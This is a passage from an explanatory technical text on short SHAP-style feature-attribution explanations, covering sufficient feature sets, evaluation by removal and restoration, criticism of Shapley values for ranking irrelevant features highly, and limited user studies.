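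Their method turns the scores from any attribution method into sufficient sets. It uses conformal prediction, a technique that sets a threshold from past examples so that errors stay below a chosen rate:

1. Compute attributions for a few hundred or more calibration images that the model didn't see in training.
2. For each image, find the highest threshold at which the features scoring above it are sufficient.
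3. For 95% confidence, choose a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95% of the images.
4. For a new image, keep every feature that scores at least this much.

The user chooses the confidence level, which determines the length of the explanation. Alkhatib and Lowry prove that if new images resemble the calibration images, the chance of leaving out a feature needed for the prediction is at most 5% at the 95% confidence level. This bound holds on average over images, not for each one. In a model with interactions, keeping extra features can also change the predicted class, so a set that includes every feature above an image's own threshold may still be insufficient.

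Alkhatib and Lowry tested five attribution methods on six image datasets. Selecting whole patches gave smaller and more coherent regions than selecting individual pixels, particularly after they put the scores for each image on a common scale. FastSHAP, which trains a separate neural network to estimate Shapley values, generally produced the smallest regions, while Kernel SHAP produced substantially larger ones. Alkhatib and Lowry's method can make any set of scores meet the chosen confidence level, but it has to keep more of the image if the scores rank the features poorly.

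## How few-feature explanations perform in tests

A test of a short explanation can measure how short it is, whether the model relies on the features it lists, or whether it helps people perform better. An explanation can pass one test and fail another. For example, an explanation that names a single random feature is as short as possible but useless.

### How long the explanations are

The length of a Kernel SHAP explanation depends mostly on a setting. The shap package keeps at most ten features by default, so counting them only confirms the default. Counting is more informative for a method with no selection step, and Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted features for one such method, TreeExplainer, the package's fast method for tree models.

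One study trained XGBoost models, each an ensemble of 100 decision trees, to detect attacks on 5G mobile networks. It then explained 268 correct alerts from three datasets with both TreeExplainer and VoTE-XAI, a program that finds a minimal sufficient set of features.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Features with a positive SHAP value | Features in one minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
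| 5G-NIDD (floods and port scans) | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA (attacks on network signalling) | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP (floods against the network core) | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The SHAP counts leave out features with negative values because those features did not help raise the alert. Whenever any value is negative, the positive values alone add up to more than the prediction minus the average. A complete SHAP explanation would also be longer than the lists counted in the table. But the counts include every positive value, however small, so a threshold would have shortened the lists. A waterfall plot with its usual ten rows would have been shorter than any of the SHAP lists or the sufficient sets for MSA.

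The sufficient sets are shorter, even though they guarantee the prediction and a list of positive SHAP values does not. But 27 to 41 features is still far more than the one to three reasons Molnar recommends for lay people.

Every top-ranked SHAP feature also appeared in VoTE-XAI's explanations, but SHAP did not rank every feature in those explanations near the top. For one kind of port scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92% of the minimal sets, yet its average SHAP value was about zero. This resembles the bank example, where having no bankruptcy was essential for approval but had a small Shapley value. However, some of the zeros may be negative values that were counted as zero, since the SHAP values in the study's results start at zero.

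Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also conclude that SHAP is less stable than VoTE-XAI across alerts of the same attack type, but they measured stability differently for the two methods. For SHAP, they measured how much a feature's SHAP value varied, and for VoTE-XAI, how often a feature appeared. In one type of flood attack, the SHAP value of the average packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28, but it was always positive, so this feature would have been on every list. Counting how often each feature made the SHAP list would have been a fairer comparison.

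### Removing and restoring features

The usual way to check whether a model relies on certain features is to remove them. A removal test ranks the features by attribution, replaces the top one with a baseline or average value, and runs the model again. It then replaces the second feature as well, and so on down the ranking. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly. A restoration test starts with every feature missing and fills in the real values from the top of the ranking. Researchers often summarise either test by the area under the resulting curve. The tests on loan data, handwritten digits and the simulated data with 60 features were all removal or restoration tests.

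For the running example $10a + 6bc$, the Shapley values rank the features in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, with a tie between $b$ and $c$:

| Number of features removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the removal test | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output in the restoration test | 0 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 |

These tests use only the ranking of the features. The Shapley values $(10, 3, 3, 0)$, the select-and-refit result $(11.5, 4.5, 0, 0)$ and the alternative $(10, 6, 0, 0)$ can all put $a$ first and $b$ second, so they can get identical scores for their first two features. The tests therefore can't detect the credit that the refit moves from dropped features to kept ones. Tests that rank features by absolute value can't detect a reversed sign either.

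A sparse explanation also ranks only the features it lists. If it lists ten of a model's 50 features, the other 40 are tied at zero. The curve should stop after ten steps, because beyond that point it depends on how the experimenter breaks the ties.

The best short list of features can differ between removal and restoration tests. Suppose a model outputs 10 if $p$ or $q$ is present, and adds 6 if $r$ is present. All three are present in the input and absent from the baseline, so the prediction is 16.

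| Features on the list | Output with only these restored | Output with only these removed |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 10 | 16 |
| $r$ | 6 | 10 |
| $p$ and $q$ | 10 | 6 |
| $p$ and $r$ | 16 | 10 |

The restoration test measures whether the listed features are enough to produce the prediction, and the removal test measures whether the model can produce it without them. The best single feature is $p$ for restoration and $r$ for removal. The best pair is $p$ and $r$ for restoration, and $p$ and $q$ for removal. The Shapley values of $p$, $q$ and $r$ are 5, 5 and 6, so a one-feature Shapley list contains $r$ and scores best on removal. A two-feature list contains $r$ and either $p$ or $q$, and scores best on restoration instead. Reporting only one of these tests therefore means choosing in advance which kind of short explanation counts as better.

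Both tests also have to fill in values for missing features, so the output may change only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. An attribution method has an advantage if it fills in values the same way as the test, as marginal Shapley values did on the loan data.

Another test, ROAR (remove and retrain), avoids the strange inputs. The experimenter removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. But this tests a different model from the one being explained. In the town where flats have either both a lift and a balcony or neither, a new model trained without the lift is just as accurate, because the balcony carries the same information. The lift would look unimportant even if the original model used only the lift.

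The results conflict, which isn't surprising given these problems. According to Sarpong and Commey, evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is the most faithful. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With correlations that low, two methods could easily pick different top five features for the same prediction.

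One comparison suggests that the efficiency property has a practical benefit. Roberts, Elahi and Chandrashekar (2022), in *On the Bias-Variance Characteristics of LIME and SHAP*, explained film recommendations with LIME and Kernel SHAP and measured how faithful the explanations were to the recommender. SHAP did better overall and where the data were sparse, meaning that the recommender had little viewing history to work with. LIME did better where the data were dense.

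Roberts and colleagues attribute SHAP's advantage to the constraint that its feature attributions must add up to a fixed total. The regression then has fewer numbers to estimate, which adds some bias but reduces the variance. When they added the same constraint to LIME, its variance fell and it improved on sparse data. Kernel SHAP's refit keeps this constraint, so a shortened explanation may keep some of the benefit.

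### Irrelevant features at the top of the list

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. All four inputs are equally likely, and the task is to explain why the output is 1 when both features are 1.

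| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. But the Shapley value of feature 1 is zero, because learning it first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel. Learning feature 2 first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the average of the two changes.

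A one-feature explanation would therefore list feature 2 and omit the feature that determines the output. Select-and-refit would also keep feature 2, with the same value of 0.25.

A removal or restoration test would reveal this mistake if it measured how close the output stays to the original prediction. Restoring feature 1 alone gives an expected output of 1, while restoring feature 2 alone gives 1.25. Removing feature 2 leaves the output unchanged, while removing feature 1 moves it to 1.25.

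The decision tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game* has the more serious version of the problem, in which the irrelevant feature ranks first. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Feature 1 is irrelevant here because the output stays 0 whatever its value, as long as features 2, 3 and 4 are 0. Its Shapley value is 0.172, while the others get −0.120 each.

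One possible defence is that feature 1's Shapley value has the opposite sign. The feature's value of 0 makes an output of 1 more likely, so a reader looking for reasons for the actual output of 0 would skip it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because feature 1 plays no part in keeping the prediction or changing it. They also found cases where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign, and the defence doesn't apply to those.

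To see how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which gives 1,048,544 predictions to explain. The last column of the table shows their counts divided by this total.

| Problem | Functions with the problem for at least one input | Share of all predictions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 75% |
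| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| The same, and both values have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The first row is the most dramatic, but it matters least for a short explanation, which leaves out features with small non-zero values. The problem in the last row is rare, and it matters most if the explanation has only one feature.

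These functions are also not typical of trained models, because the table counts every possible function equally. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the criticism to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes. Neither paper shows how often irrelevant features outrank relevant ones in practice. The 5G study, which provides some evidence on this, found relevant features with SHAP values near zero, but no top-ranked SHAP feature that was missing from the logic-based explanations.

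One could reply to the criticism that Shapley values and sufficient sets explain different things. In the two-feature example, the Shapley values account for the output being 0.25 above average, while the sufficient set is enough to keep it at 1. Huang and Marques-Silva accept that the two measures differ, but maintain that an irrelevant feature should get no importance. They support this by proving that a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature.

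This isn't really independent evidence. Any change that alters the prediction has to break every sufficient set, so the features that appear in minimal changes are the same as those that appear in minimal sufficient sets. But the proof does show that relevance should matter to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

Herren and Hahn describe a similar, earlier argument from 2020. Kumar and colleagues argued that Shapley values are not well suited to explaining models. Chen and colleagues replied that the general approach is sound and that users have to work out which version fits their problem.

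The critics have since moved closer to this position. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) attributes the failures to the value function, not to Shapley values, and Létoffé and colleagues recommend "corrected SHAP scores", which use a value function built on sufficient sets. One simple such function is 1 if a coalition guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In the decision tree, features 2, 3 and 4 get a third each and feature 1 gets 0.

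The change is large for the bank that requires no bankruptcy and either an income or a guarantor:

| Feature | Ordinary Shapley value | Value based on sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.123 | 0.167 |
| Guarantor | 0.123 | 0.167 |
| No bankruptcy | 0.018 | 0.667 |

This approach can shorten an explanation without a lasso, because an irrelevant feature never makes a coalition sufficient, so it is a null feature. It doesn't help when every feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set, as here. The values also add up to 1 whatever the prediction is, so they no longer measure how far each feature moved the output. Computing each coalition's value requires a check over all possible inputs, which is much harder than averaging over background data.

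### When it is safe to discard a feature

Developers may want to remove a feature from a model because its SHAP values are small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that this can go wrong even if the values are zero throughout the data, and that shuffling each column of the data separately solves the problem when the values are exactly zero. They also proved a similar result for small values, which is more useful because estimates are rarely exactly zero.

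The theorem requires marginal filling-in and a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, such as a probability. The background data and the rows to explain must both come from the shuffled data. Suppose the average absolute SHAP value of a feature over these rows is at most $\varepsilon$, and the model has $d$ features. Then there is a function $g$ that doesn't use the feature and stays close to the model $f$:

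$$E\left[(f(X^*) - g(X^*))^2\right] < d^2 \varepsilon$$

Here $X^*$ is a random row of the shuffled data. For Kernel SHAP, the bound is $d^2(\varepsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the gap between the computed values and the values Kernel SHAP would converge to with enough data. The proof works directly with Kernel SHAP's output, so it doesn't require the estimates to be close to the true Shapley values.

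In the town with lifts and balconies, the lift's SHAP value was zero for every flat before shuffling, although the model's prices ranged from −€5,000 with only a lift to €10,000 with both features. After shuffling, all four combinations are equally common, and the lift's SHAP value is +€1,250 for flats with both features or neither and −€1,250 for the others. Its average absolute value is €1,250, so the lift no longer looks safe to discard.

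The same example shows how loose the bound is. The prices span €15,000, so rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 makes $\varepsilon$ 0.083. With two features, the bound is $4 \times 0.083 = 0.33$. The best function that ignores the lift is off by €2,500 for every flat, which is a mean squared error of 0.028 on this scale. The bound is therefore 12 times the actual error. It is also uninformative, because for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, a function that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

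With more features, $\varepsilon$ has to be tiny for the bound to be useful. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.1 (a mean squared error of 0.01) requires an average absolute SHAP value of at most 0.0001 with 10 features and 0.000004 with 50. Few estimates are that precise, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the shuffled procedure is sound in principle than as a rule for choosing a cutoff.

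The error is also an average over shuffled rows, which may differ a lot from real ones. In this town, half the shuffled flats are real combinations, so the mean squared error on real flats is at most twice the bound. When many features are strongly correlated, real combinations may be a very small share of the shuffled data, so the error bound for them is correspondingly weaker.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that the theorem applies directly to real implementations of Kernel SHAP, but the proof requires each attribution to be a linear function of the coalition values. This holds for ordinary regression, but not when lasso first uses those values to choose which features to keep. Setting `l1_reg=0` turns off the lasso step, so the guarantee applies.

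Even then, Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for discarding features, because better methods exist. They wrote the paper because scientists already use SHAP this way. The theorem also applies only to removing a feature from the whole model, so it guarantees nothing about a feature with a small SHAP value in a single explanation.

### Tests with people

Lundberg and Lee ran two small user studies for their 2017 paper with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should match how people who understand the model explain it. They described a simple model, asked people to divide the credit for its output, and compared the most common answer with the results from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT.

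In the first study, 30 people explained a sickness score of 2 by dividing it between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 if a patient has only one of the symptoms, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of adding 5 when it comes first and subtracting 3 when it comes second.

In the second study, 52 people divided the \$5 that the three men won in the quiz. The Shapley values for the men are \$3, \$2 and \$0. Lundberg and Lee report that in both studies, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods.

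The sickness study is a weak test of Shapley values in particular. The two symptoms play identical roles, so any method that treats them alike and divides the full score gives them 1 each. The quiz is a stronger test, since people could reasonably have given all the money to the winner. But reporting only the most common answer doesn't show how many people disagreed with it.

Neither study tested short explanations. Each involved only two or three features, so there was nothing to shorten, and participants produced explanations instead of using them. Participants also knew the model's rule, which most people who read a SHAP explanation don't. The studies suggest that people can find the Shapley division fair, but not that it helps them predict what a model will do, notice its mistakes or make better decisions.

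A 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Herren and Hahn, found that many professional data scientists misinterpret Shapley values. A shorter list of features gives them fewer values to misread, but it doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

Kulesza's study of song recommendations came closer to testing length because it varied how complete the explanations were, but it didn't use Shapley values. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would have to show different groups the same SHAP values for the same predictions, with three features, ten features or all of them, and measure how well each group anticipates the model's output or catches its errors. Neither Lundberg and Lee's studies nor Kulesza's did this.

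Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that shorter explanations reduce the load on security analysts, but they leave usability studies to future work. In a separate experiment, they used a language model in place of an expert, giving it logic-based explanations and asking it for ways to counter the attack. They describe the results as encouraging, but say that a language model can't replace expert judgement.

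Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's review of false alarms suggests one way a short list of features could hinder an analyst. The detector for the 5G-NIDD data raised 37 false alarms. The explanations of these alarms included traffic volume and packet size, as those of real attacks did, but lacked features describing the route and the connection handshake. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani think this difference could help an expert dismiss false alarms. An analyst who sees only the top three features couldn't use it, because a feature missing from the list might have ranked fourth.
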